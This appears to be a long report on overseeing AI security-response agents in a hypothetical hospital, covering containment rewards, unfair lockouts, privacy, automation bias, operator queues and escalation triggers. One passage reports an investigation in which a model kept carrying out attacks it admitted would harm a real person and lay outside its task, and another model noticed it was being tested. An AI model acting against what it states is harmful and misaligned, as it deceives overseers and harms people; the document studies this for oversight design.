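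Suppose the charge is a minutes per person and b minutes per mailbox. The reset beats the block when 4 + a < 1 + 500a, which means a must exceed about 0.006 minutes. The hospital therefore only has to regard one person's lockout as worse than a delay of about a third of a second, which few people would dispute. The reset beats the search when 4 + a < 3 + 5,500b, so if a is 0.02, b must exceed about 0.0002 minutes. A change in the facts could reverse the choice much more easily. If the agent took 15 minutes to identify the account instead of 4, the reset would total 15.02 minutes and the original charges would favour the block.

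The charges also don't account for fairness. The charge is 10 minutes whether a response locks out 500 people chosen at random or the same 500 night and remote workers every time. A charge per mailbox is also crude, because it is the same whether a search only reports if a known phishing message is present or opens every message.

The person who sets the penalties for disruptive responses rarely works nights. Flechais and Chalhoub (2023), in *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics*, summarise earlier work on the ethics of risk, which warns that the people who decide about a risk may not be the ones who bear it. The same work calls it a fallacy that only technical people can decide about technical risks. Night staff and their managers should have a say in the penalty for locking night staff out.

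### Experiments on what agents neglect

No published experiment appears to measure how often a response agent recommends unfair or needlessly invasive containment. The closest simulation tests the mechanism on servers instead of people. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simulated network of 16 machines. The reward deducted 0.1 for most compromised machines, 1 for a compromised server, 1 for restoring a machine and 10 for a damaging action by the attacker. The reward left out three servers, which held a database, a public-facing service and the login system.

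The agent trained on this reward scored highest of those tested. It protected the server that the reward covered and left the other three undefended. Damage to those three was about as bad as under an agent that only watched the network.

Mujtaba and colleagues removed the three servers from the reward on purpose, so the result can't show how often developers make such omissions by accident, but it does show that good training won't make up for them. The simulation has no staff or groups of staff, and its measure of confidentiality covers only what the attacker reaches, so a defender could search every mailbox without penalty.

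They also tried to repair the agent without retraining it, by mixing its policy with a second one that favours protecting the neglected servers:

policy = (1 − α) × reward policy + α × protective policy

With α at 1, almost every action served the chosen aim, but the original reward fell. With α at 0.5, about half the actions served that aim. This measure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it counts the kind of action the second policy is designed to choose. Damage to the protected servers also fell, which is better evidence.

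A training bonus worked well on a network of 16 machines, where about 91% of actions served the aim, but its effect collapsed as the network grew towards 61 machines. An agent told to protect confidentiality still left the attacker free to damage servers that mattered for other reasons. For a hospital, adding a penalty for privacy violations won't necessarily make responses fairer.

Another version switched to the protective policy only after the attacker had hit one of the neglected servers. That delay may be tolerable for a server that staff can restore, but it wouldn't work for mailbox searches, because the loss of privacy can't be undone.

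Hicks and colleagues advise developers to keep rewards sparse and avoid unnecessary shaping, since added terms may let an agent collect reward without defending anything. They also want developers to justify and document each choice. For the hospital, this advice favours a reward with few terms, with caps on lockouts enforced outside the agent.

### Asking a model, or a person, about a dilemma

A language model has no reward formula that a hospital could inspect, and asking it what it would do in a dilemma may not show how it would act. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes simulations run after a July 2026 security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. The investigators made a series of edits to the summary that Mythos 5 had of its earlier work. With more edits, the model more often answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person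 and fall outside its task, but it attacked just as often.

This evidence comes from one model carrying out attacks, so it doesn't provide a rate for defensive agents. The investigators also left out their results for another model, GPT-6 Astra, because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Still, a hospital should score what its agent does when it has access to the mailbox-search tool and give little weight to what the agent says about privacy.

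People don't reliably choose the less invasive response either. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) gave 151 US adults a scenario in which an AI tool had identified eight employees as likely to click on phishing emails. Participants could choose up to two of five responses. Half had just taken a three-minute lesson on checking AI output, which included a short part on ethics, and the rest had taken one on ordinary computer security. Of those who took the lesson on AI output, 22.4% chose closer monitoring of the eight employees' email, compared with 32.0% of the others.

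This difference is not statistically significant, although Aydin calls it significant. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time if the lesson had no effect. The participants were members of the public answering one question about a hypothetical company, so the result is weak evidence about how operators would decide. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that adding a person to the decision automatically protects privacy.

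The rest of the literature is mostly interviews and argument. Flechais and Chalhoub interviewed 15 security experts, who described conflicts between technical and personal considerations in their decisions and worried about handing those decisions to AI. Fifteen interviews can show that practitioners face these problems, but not how often. Two other papers make reasonable arguments but provide no measurements. Kulothungan (2025), in *Securing the AI Frontier*, argues that biased training data could lead security software to flag some demographic groups too often, and that such software may collect more data than it needs. Patel and Weinbaum, in *When machines judge without knowing*, point out that an aggressive response can disrupt legitimate users or use too much personal data, while a slow one can expose personal data to the attacker.

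### Why small groups set off more alarms

The evidence is better for detection, the step before containment. Many detectors look for rare behaviour, and a small group's behaviour is rare partly because the group is small. *FairOD* (2020) shows that as the difference in size between two groups grows, the detector gives the smaller group higher outlier scores and flags more of its members. If investigators can check only a fixed number of cases, they also check too few people in the larger group. An intruder at the hospital who stole a day worker's account and used it at noon would then be less likely to be checked.

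*Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) makes the related point that what a detector treats as mainstream may simply be what the majority does. At the hospital, a seemingly neutral description such as "logs in from abroad" may fit staff with family overseas far more often than their colleagues. The paper reports that a modified detector treated groups much more evenly on real-world datasets, with a small loss in detection quality. Neither paper deals with automatic containment.

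Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for everyone, but it can also make the remaining ones more unevenly distributed between groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) illustrates this with census records, flagging people who match at least a set number of attributes. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 attributes on average and Black women 1.49, a 2.5-fold difference. With a threshold of three matches, the system flagged 69.6% of the men and 16.9% of the women, a ratio of about four. With a threshold of five, it flagged 34.3% and 2.2%, a ratio of more than 15.

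At seven matches the ratio reached 107, which implies that the system flagged 46 of the 601 men and just one of the 1,399 women. Flagging one more woman would have halved the ratio. The absolute gap shrank from about 53 percentage points to under 8. A stricter threshold therefore spared most people in both groups, but nearly all the remaining errors fell on men. The hospital can apply the same reasoning to login records, but it can't assume the same numbers because these came from census attributes.

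*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 to find staff, or intruders posing as staff, who misuse access to company data. The detector compares what a person opens with that person's role, team and meetings, and its false-positive rate is below 0.01%. Kantchelian and colleagues check that certain categories of employee aren't over-represented among the people it flags, but they give no figures, so outsiders can't judge the result.

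Even if the overall error rate is very low, the few errors could fall mostly on one group. Facade discards an alert when several people with similar colleagues did similar things at about the same time. This sensibly removes alarms about shared projects, but it could help the hospital's day pharmacists more than the only pharmacist on duty at night, who has no colleague doing the same work.

### Blocking an address that many people share

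The clearest field evidence about unequal responses comes from shared internet addresses. Many internet providers, especially in Africa and parts of Asia, have fewer addresses than subscribers, so they put hundreds or thousands of people behind each one. Subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. In 2025, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, reported how Cloudflare's systems and customers treat shared addresses. They trained a classifier to recognise these addresses, using more than 200,000 known examples alongside ordinary addresses and those of privacy services.

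Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely cause is that many legitimate users together exceed a limit meant for one user. Automated traffic doesn't explain the difference. The median share of bot requests was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for the rest, and the mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%.

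This is large-scale evidence about actual responses, but it counts addresses instead of people, and slowing traffic is milder than locking an account. Bots are only one reason to limit an address, so addresses with equal bot rates may still differ in other risks. Even so, it is a good example of a rule that mentions no group but still falls more heavily on people in poorer regions.

The hospital's own grading also has a flaw. It lets the agent block one outside internet address for an hour without approval. If the address belongs to a mobile network, the block could cut off every staff member using that network abroad, as well as patients trying to reach the hospital's website. The hospital could have the agent check how many accounts used the address in the past month and ask the operator if there were more than three. That check would miss patients who never log in, so a list of known shared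 addresses would help too.

### Comparing lockouts by group

A hospital can look for the same pattern in its own records. For each group, staff divide the number of wrongful lockouts by the number of legitimate users and record how long each person waited to get back to work. The table shows invented data for one month.

| | Day staff on site | Night and remote staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
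| Accounts | 5,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Wrongful lockouts | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrongful lockout rate | 0.1% | 2% | 0.27% |
| Average time to restore | 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Lockouts that stopped an intruder | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Share of lockouts that were correct | 50% | 17% | 32% |

Night and remote workers are wrongly locked out at twenty times the rate of day workers, a gap that the low overall rate of 0.27% does not show. If the mistakes fell at random within each group, about one in five night and remote workers would be wrongly locked out at least once in a year, compared with about one in eighty day workers.

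Waiting time widens the gap. The operator can release a day worker in five minutes, but at night she may be busy, and confirming the identity of someone abroad takes longer. Averaged over everyone in each group, time lost to wrongful lockouts is 0.005 minutes per person for day staff and 0.9 minutes for the others, 180 times as much. An audit that counted only lockouts would miss most of this difference.

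Wrongful lockout rates can be misleading for small groups. If rates were equal, between one and two of the month's 15 wrongful lockouts would be expected among the 500, so ten is far too many to be bad luck. But a team of 50 with the average rate of 0.27% has about a one-in-eight chance of at least one wrongful lockout in any month, and a single one puts its rate at 2%. If the hospital compares eight such teams every month, it should expect roughly one false alarm about unfairness each time. Staff should report the counts with the rates and combine several months before they judge a small team.

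The audit will also miss people who never complain, such as a temporary nurse who borrows a colleague's computer, unless the random sample of alerts used for calibration includes enough night and remote accounts.

Testers can use simulation to check for unfairness before anyone loses access. They write two versions of an incident that differ only in whose account is involved, such as a day pharmacist's or an overseas contractor's, and compare how often the agent locks the account. For a language-model agent, they should also test versions that differ only in the person's name. If the agent locks the account in 10% of runs of one version and 20% of runs of the other, they would need about 200 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

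### Are unusual logins really riskier?

A security manager might object that the agent is right to be more suspicious of night and foreign logins, because intruders often work at odd hours and from other countries. The manager may well be right. In the invented month, the agent caught two stolen accounts among 500 night and remote staff (0.4%) and five among 5,000 day staff (0.1%). If it caught every stolen account, the risk was four times as high for night and remote staff.

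If night staff accounts are at higher risk than day staff accounts, an agent that estimates risk correctly will wrongly lock out legitimate night staff more often, because it starts from a higher risk estimate and needs less further evidence to reach the threshold. Making the two error rates equal would mean either ignoring real attacks on night staff or locking out more day staff for no reason.

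But a fourfold difference in risk is weak support for a twentyfold difference in mistakes. The bottom row of the table also shows that half of the day lockouts stopped an intruder, compared with one in six of the others, so the agent seems to be acting on poorer evidence when the login comes at night or from abroad. To check this, the hospital should compare alerts that scored just above the threshold, since the averages include obvious cases that any threshold would catch. If 5% of those borderline alerts are real for day staff and 1% for the others, the scores are miscalibrated for the smaller group and the hospital should recalibrate that group's scores separately. Seven intruders in a month are too few for this comparison, which would need a year or more of records.

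Even a correct estimate of risk doesn't determine the response. It can justify asking somebody in a foreign hotel for a second proof of identity, which takes half a minute, but not a lockout that takes 45 minutes. The agent can also check the rota before it treats a foreign login as suspicious. The Cloudflare figures are a reason not to assume that such estimates are correct, since the addresses that customers limited more often were no worse than the others on the one risk that Giotsas and Fayed measured.

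### Data read and data needed

Investigating reduces people's privacy even when the agent takes no containment action. Hospital mailboxes hold patients' details, sickness notes and letters to union representatives. Flechais and Chalhoub describe the well-known theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. A nurse who emails her manager about a miscarriage doesn't expect security software to summarise the email for an operator.

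*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 sources on monitoring staff for security and other purposes. It recommends collecting only what the task requires, and warns that heavy monitoring can produce so many alerts that important ones are missed. In several of its cases, data spread beyond its original purpose. Barclays introduced software that gave managers anonymous figures on time spent working, then extended it to track individuals. The clothing chain H&M kept notes on the health and family problems of staff in Nuremberg, which came to light when the files were accidentally exposed on a shared drive. Managers made these decisions, so the cases are not evidence about how response agents behave. But an agent's investigation notes can also contain personal details, which could be reused or exposed in the same ways.

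To limit what Google's Facade monitors, Kantchelian and colleagues record only actions that may involve sensitive company data, and leave out personal accounts, general browsing and private meetings. In their evaluation, analysts who examined the ten most suspicious people each day found three or four of 15 simulated attackers, in a company of more than 100,000 employees. Most of the people they examined would have been innocent, but the analysts didn't need to look closely at anyone else that day.

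The hospital can audit its own agent by logging every item the agent fetches and comparing the log with what the decision required. Suppose the agent investigated the pharmacist by reading the login records, her rota entry and all 6,000 messages in her mailbox, but needed only the login records and rota entry to make its decision. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what it needed, so the testers should replay the incident in simulation without giving the agent access to the mailbox. If the agent makes the same decisions without mailbox access in many such incidents, the hospital can remove its permission to read mailboxes.

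The replay will sometimes show that the data was useful. If 2% of investigations go wrong without the mailbox, the hospital has to decide whether that justifies opening it in the other 98%. Often it can allow more limited access. The agent could first search for the identifier of a known phishing message, receive only a list of the accounts that got it, and then open messages only in those accounts. This search still covers 5,500 mailboxes, but it exposes much less than reading one mailbox in full. The audit should therefore count messages opened and people identified as well as mailboxes searched. Those people include patients and relatives who never agreed to the hospital's staff policies.

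### Auditing by group without a new file on staff

To compare lockouts by group, the hospital has to know who belongs to which group. The rota and login records already show who works nights or remotely. Ethnicity, disability and religion are much harder, because the SOC has no reason to hold that information, and an intruder or hostile manager could do harm with a file that links it to security alerts. Without it, though, the hospital can't tell whether a rule about foreign logins mainly affects staff from one background.

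One answer is to keep the two sets of data apart. The SOC sends a small team in the personnel department a list of the accounts it wrongly locked and their waiting times. That team matches the list to equality-monitoring data that staff gave voluntarily, and sends back only totals. It withholds totals for groups of fewer than, say, ten people, because a figure for a group of two would identify its members. The agent never gets access to the equality data. Whether the hospital may reuse that data this way is also a legal question, and staff should know about the reuse beforehand.

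This arrangement has two weaknesses. People who decline to give the information may differ from those who provide it, and withholding small totals hides the smallest groups, which the work on outlier detection suggests are most at risk. Filling these gaps by guessing ethnicity from names would be inaccurate and intrusive. For very small groups, the hospital might do better to investigate every wrongful lockout and ask the person what happened.

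### Findings that should send a decision to the operator

Some findings concern the response that the agent is about to carry out. It should stop and ask the operator whenever

- the response applies to a category of people, such as everyone abroad, instead of named accounts;
- the address it wants to block appears to serve many users;
- it wants to open the contents of messages or patient records, or to search accounts that have no link to the alert;
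- a slower response would contain the same attack while locking out far fewer people or reading far less.

In the last case, the agent should present both responses and how long each would take. The operator may have good reason to choose the broad one, for instance if ransomware is spreading and four minutes is too long.

Other findings come from the audit and should change what the agent does next time. The hospital might act when one group's wrongful lockout rate is more than four times another's, based on at least ten lockouts, or when one group waits more than twice as long as another for access to be restored. It should also act if changing only the name in a paired simulation changes the agent's response. These limits are made-up examples, and the hospital should set its own before it sees the results.

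At the earlier figures of $30 for a review, $5,000 for the delay to a real attack and $100 for an ordinary wrongful lockout, asking the operator about all 12 night-time and remote lockouts in the month would cost $10,360 and prevent $1,000 of harm. The hospital can do better by having the agent pause the session and ask the user for a second proof of identity. The pharmacist would supply it and carry on working. The agent would refer a case to the operator only if the user failed the check or couldn't reach their phone.

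## How well operators judge, and how many requests they can handle

Sending a decision to the operator helps only if she judges it correctly and answers before the intruder does the damage. The hospital can treat her review much like a detector, with an error rate that staff can measure and a capacity they can calculate.

### Automation bias, complacency and loss of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead an operator to make errors of commission, such as isolating the patient-record server because the agent wrongly recommended it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an intruder because the agent raised no alarm.

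Complacency is a gradual drop in how much people check a machine that has nearly always been right. According to Ghanem, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners. Training did not remove it, but people became more watchful when the machine's reliability varied. Much of that research used simulated flying and similar laboratory tasks, so it doesn't show how common complacency is in a SOC.

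Operators also lose practice, though this takes longer. If the agent handles every easy case of a stolen account for a year, the operator sees only the difficult ones and has little recent experience to draw on. Ghanem takes this point, which is an argument rather than a measured result, from Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial automation four decades ago.

High alert volume also makes review worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines a SOC as having alert fatigue when one or more of three measures exceeds a limit the SOC has set: the share of alerts nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. Overloaded analysts mute whole classes of alert, skim by severity or rely on the tool's severity score, and a skilled intruder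 can exploit the resulting gaps.

In one large SOC that the survey cites, only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy doesn't show how well analysts review alerts. Most of the evidence that accuracy falls during a shift comes from analysts' own reports.

### An experiment on 167 analysts

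*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, a Microsoft study in which 167 outside security analysts each sorted 25 emails that the company's employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without the phishing triage agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The other 59 received the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but did not know an agent was involved.

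The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue. One harmless email was marked "malicious", and one malicious email was marked "not malicious" with a plausible explanation. The table compares analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked without the agent. The figures in its first two rows are calculated from the shares of analysts who answered correctly.

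| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' mistakes with the verdict | Analysts' mistakes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly says "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrongly says "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

The last row is clear evidence of automation bias. Analysts missed attacks nearly three times as often when the agent had called them harmless.

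The third row matters more for containment, because it covers cases where the agent would act but shouldn't. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, since analysts who didn't see the verdicts made almost as many mistakes on the same emails. But each analyst saw only one planted email of this kind, so the comparison rests on roughly 108 decisions. Seeing the verdict could plausibly do anything from lowering the error rate by 13 percentage points to raising it by 25.

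Whatever the cause, review stopped fewer than half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. The analysts' error rates (54% and 12%) were close to those of the hypothetical error-prone operator described earlier, who approved 50% of false alarms and refused 10% of real attacks.

The payment scheme may explain some of this. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so they could expect the most points by answering "malicious" whenever they thought the chance was above 20%. An operator deciding whether to isolate a server has reason to demand more evidence. Sorting emails is also a different task from containment. Bono works for the company that sells the agent.

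Experts in other fields sometimes avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on work like their own. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

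A military experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. When an AI gave wrong advice on an easy identification task, the predicted share who followed it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Neither a background in AI nor success in practice rounds made a clear difference. Expertise may well reduce automation bias, but Microsoft's participants were also professionals, and their expertise did not protect them when the agent labeled attacks harmless.

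### What security staff would hand over

*Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, SOUPS 2024) reports interviews with 27 security experts, most of them managers, from 23 organisations. The experts wanted to approve major-incident responses, including isolating machines, when there was time and the consequences could be far-reaching. They would let software take urgent, reversible actions itself and inform them. When a successful attack would do serious damage, they would rather undo a hasty response than wait too long.

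They would not hand over crisis communication to software, or let it correct employees' misbehaviour by itself. They were willing to automate routine work completely, such as distributing and checking user privileges. A hospital should be more careful about automating privileges, because removing the wrong one could keep a pharmacist out of the drug system.

The experts had trouble applying control on the loop, in which software acts unless a person vetoes it. This suggests that a SOC shouldn't expect staff who haven't rehearsed to know when to step in. The experts still saw the use of AI as hypothetical for most daily tasks, so the interviews show what managers say they want, not what operators do on shift. They also include no counts.

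*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, SOUPS 2025) reports on a study of 18 Google analysts who investigate incidents themselves. The task was writing incident summaries, not deciding on containment. In 211 comparisons between summaries by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, and summaries by colleagues, analysts faulted the model's summaries for missing details in 35% of cases and for factual errors in 42%. Some exaggerated an incident's severity or reported repairs that had not been made. An operator who relied on such a summary could approve an isolation for a threat much smaller than described.

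The analysts disagreed about handing over even the writing of summaries. Seven preferred to edit the model's drafts and five preferred to write alone, largely because finding the model's mistakes took so much effort. One analyst valued writing summaries because it forced a check that the investigation had answered every question, and automation would remove that practice. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance.

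Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. This is good evidence for collaboration on summaries, but Kramer and colleagues did not count how many of the model's errors remained after editing. They warn that tired analysts may miss some, and suggest that colleagues regularly check a sample.

### The queue in front of one operator

Suppose each request takes the hospital's operator 10 minutes on average, so she can handle six an hour. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

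mean delay = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Both rates are per hour, and the delay is the time from a request's arrival to her answer. At three requests an hour, the mean delay is 1 ÷ (6 − 3) hours, or 20 minutes. The table's last column shows how many answers would take longer than 29 minutes, the average time criminal intruders took to reach a second system in CrowdStrike's 2025 figures.

| Requests an hour | Share of her time in use | Mean delay | Answers later than 29 minutes |
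|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 62% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 79% |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Delays rise this steeply because the operator can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. If no requests arrive between 01:00 and 01:30, she loses that half-hour of capacity, and three requests that arrive together at 01:30 still have to queue. Going from 5 to 5.5 requests an hour adds only 10% to her work but doubles the delay.

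The figures depend on how much review times vary. If every request took exactly 10 minutes, the mean delay at five requests an hour would be 35 minutes instead of an hour, but it would still grow without limit as arrivals approached six an hour.

Skimming requests shortens the queue. At five requests an hour, cutting the average review from 10 minutes to 8 reduces the mean delay from an hour to 24 minutes. A manager who looks only at response times would see a large improvement, even if the operator had saved the two minutes by no longer checking the rota. Adding a second operator to the same queue would reduce the delay to about 12 minutes while keeping the average review at 10 minutes.

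### When an attack sends twelve requests at once

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but a single intruder can cause many of them. Suppose an intruder reaches twelve machines within a minute during an otherwise quiet eight-hour shift, and the agent sends a request about each. That averages 1.5 requests an hour over the shift, for which the formula gives a mean delay of about 13 minutes. But the operator answers the first request after 10 minutes and the last after two hours, so the mean delay is actually 65 minutes.

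An intruder can also create the queue on purpose by triggering false alarms. If twelve arrive just before a request about the patient-record server, and the operator works in order of arrival, she won't finish the server request for more than two hours.

Answering the most dangerous request first would solve much of this problem, because the server's request would then wait only for the review already in progress. Changing the queue also helped most in the Microsoft trial. Analysts could find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent closed the emails it judged harmless and they reviewed only the rest. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this change and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

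But if the agent's verdicts are wrong, a queue based on them will be wrong too. Bono recommends letting the agent close emails it judges "not malicious" because analysts usually agree with those verdicts. Yet when the agent wrongly labelled attacks "not malicious", analysts who saw those verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks. Nobody would catch them if the agent closed the emails unseen. The hospital can avoid part of this risk by ordering requests by the target's grade, which an intruder can't change by misleading the agent. It can also combine the twelve requests about one intruder into a single request.

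### Approving every action or auditing a sample

An expert whom Roch and colleagues interviewed summed up the case for approving every action as "never trust, and verify". A person who checks each containment before it runs can stop a mistake before it affects anybody. But Ghanem argues that approval at high volume becomes a formality. He would let the agent act alone within set limits and have people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. He says this catches more errors, but later in his paper he lists the claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

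Suppose a hospital's containment agent proposes 100 actions a day, ten of them wrong, and staff have 200 minutes for review. They can spend two minutes deciding whether to approve each action, or ten minutes auditing each of 20 chosen at random. If a careful auditor recognises 90% of mistakes, the audit finds 10 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.8 mistakes a day on average. Reviewing every action would find as many if staff recognised 18% of mistakes in two minutes each.

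Two minutes is close to the pace in the Microsoft trial, where analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 1.8 minutes on a harmless email and 2.8 on a malicious one. The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes. Those analysts rejected 46% of the false "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, approvers would stop 4.6 of the ten wrong actions before they ran. The audit would catch more only if approvers rejected fewer than 18% of the wrong actions.

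It might fall that far in daily work. Participants in the trial worked for less than an hour, earned more for accurate answers, and knew that one in five "malicious" verdicts was wrong. An operator who has just approved 500 sound requests in a row may check the next one much less closely. Ghanem's hypothesis predicts such a decline, but the trial was too short to test it.

Counting mistakes also somewhat understates the value of audits, which are most useful for finding faults that repeat. If one bad rule caused all ten wrong actions, the audit would have about a seven-in-eight chance of catching at least one on the first day, and staff could then correct the rule. An operator who refuses a few of those actions one at a time may never notice that they share a cause.

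Human operators did better than the software agents in the cyber-range trial by Nyberg and colleagues. But the operators chose their own actions instead of approving an agent's proposals, so the results are stronger evidence for human judgement than for asking operators to approve an agent's actions.

The choice between auditing and requiring approval depends largely on how much harm a mistake can do before an audit finds it. For a staff laptop that the operator can release in five minutes, auditing a sample is reasonable, since approving every isolation would use up her time. For the patient-record server, finding a mistake the next morning would be too late, so the hospital should keep requiring approval and keep such requests rare enough for her to review properly. Under the queueing formula, she can answer 90% of requests within 29 minutes only if no more than about 1.2 arrive each hour.

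The auditors need protection from automation bias too. They should record their own judgement before they see the agent's, and their sample should include alerts that the agent closed.

### Testing the review desk

The hospital can start by comparing the operator's approval rate with how often the agent is right. If she approved 98 of 100 requests and staff later establish that 20 were wrong, she must have approved at least 18 of the wrong ones. As Ghanem puts it, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". But a lower approval rate proves little by itself. If she had refused 20 requests at random, her approval rate would have matched the agent's 80% accuracy, but she would still have approved about 16 of the 20 wrong requests.

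The time an operator takes to decide can show that she couldn't have reviewed the request. If opening the login records and the rota takes a minute, an operator who approves after four seconds can't have looked at either. A long decision time doesn't prove that she was careful, since she may have been on the phone. Staff should compare decision times at the start and end of a shift, and with short and long queues, to find out when she starts to hurry.

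The hospital can measure operators' judgement directly with test cases whose answers are known, built the way Bono built them. Staff take an old alert whose cause they established, such as the pharmacist's login from her holiday flat, and attach the sort of explanation the agent would give for a stolen account. They should also include real attacks, or an operator could pass every test by refusing every request. The threshold calculation needs two error rates from these tests: the share of false alarms for which the operator approves containment, and the share of real attacks for which she refuses it.

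Approving a test request must never run the command. Operators should know that some requests are tests, be told the correct answer right after each one, and get no tests during a real incident. Tests also take up operators' time. If three real requests arrive each hour, adding one test an hour would raise the mean delay from 20 minutes to 30, while adding one test per eight-hour shift would raise it by about a minute.

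An operator who works 20 shifts a month and gets one test per shift would see about 30 false alarms in three months if half the tests were false alarms. If she approved 15 of them, her true rate of approving false alarms would probably lie between one-third and two-thirds. That range is narrow enough to show that her approval is weak protection, but too wide to distinguish her from a slightly better colleague. The tests may also make her more alert, so her results could worsen if the hospital stopped testing.

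Some test cases should arrive without the agent's recommendation, to measure whether operators are losing the ability to judge alerts unaided and to help identify why they make mistakes. Suppose an operator approves half of the false alarms when she sees the recommendation. If she still approves nearly half without it, hiding it will achieve little, and she needs better evidence, more training or more time. If she approves only 15% without it, the recommendation is misleading her, and the hospital should let her judge each alert before showing her the recommendation.

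## Designing the request to the operator and the default if no one answers

The operator at the hypothetical hospital can promptly answer only about one request an hour, so the hospital has to choose which decisions are worth her time. It also has to decide what each request contains and what the agent does if she doesn't answer.

### Triggers and their cost in requests

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, gives a compact rule:

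escalate if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, τ is a confidence threshold, and B is the most the agent may spend without approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, adds sensitive data as a common trigger. A SOC needs several more triggers. The table lists seven, with invented numbers of requests for each during one eight-hour shift.

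| Trigger | Example | What it catches | Requests per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action graded as high-harm | Isolating the drug cabinet's computer | Serious harm, even when the agent is confident | 1 |
| Weak or conflicting evidence | A foreign login by someone on booked leave | Alerts the agent is likely to misjudge | 12 |
| Missing context | The change calendar is a day out of date | Legitimate work the agent has no record of | 2 |
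| Unfamiliar situation | A program with no similar past alerts | Confident mistakes outside the agent's experience | 2 |
| Sensitive data | Opening the messages in a mailbox | Loss of privacy that nobody can undo | 2 |
| Many people affected | Blocking an address that 60 accounts use | Wide harm from a mild-looking action | 0.5 |
| Cap reached | An eleventh laptop isolation within an hour | One fault repeated on many machines | 0.5 |

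That makes 20 requests a shift, or 2.5 an hour. Under the same queueing assumptions, 18% of answers would take longer than 29 minutes. Suppose ten of the 12 requests about weak evidence concern staff laptops. The threshold for isolating a laptop is only 0.03, so weak evidence is often enough for the agent to act without asking. Dropping those ten requests leaves 1.25 an hour and cuts late answers to about 10%. A rule with the same τ for every target would keep all ten.

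Low confidence can't replace the triggers for missing context and unfamiliar situations, because an agent with no record of an approved migration may be very confident that it has found ransomware. Those triggers have to rely on something else, such as the age of the change calendar or a count of similar past alerts. Checking the calendar's age adds few requests on a normal night, but if the calendar stops updating, every alert that depends on it becomes a request. The hospital should then send one request about the broken calendar instead of one for each alert.

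Aaron Bugal, a security chief at Sophos, told PCQuest that unfamiliar attack techniques may need a senior analyst. He also said that autonomous functions review and close more than half of the cases in the company's managed service. The vendor's figure doesn't show how many cases the software closed correctly.

The trigger for asking an operator about sensitive data is easy to leave out because reading data doesn't change the system. Splunk's software for coordinating responses lets read-only actions run without approval for that reason. If a hospital applied the same exemption to its mail system, an agent could read every mailbox without asking.

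### What the operator needs to see

A request such as "Threat on SRV-014. Approve or deny?" is almost useless to an operator at 3 a.m. She may not remember that SRV-014 is the patient-record server, and she can't tell what she would be approving. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires approvers to have the full context of the action. The hypothetical hospital's request has eight parts.

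| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Disconnect the server from the hospital network |
| Target | The patient-record server, which every ward uses |
| Evidence and its source | A program is renaming files rapidly (server log). A technician's account started it from a new country (login service). |
| Uncertainty | 60% chance of a real attack, based on only 20 past alerts. The change calendar is nine hours old. |
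| Expected side effects | Every ward loses its records for about 90 minutes |
| Less harmful alternative | Keep blocking the server's outside connections and telephone the technician |
| How to undo it | The on-call engineer reconnects the server. Staff last rehearsed this three weeks ago. |
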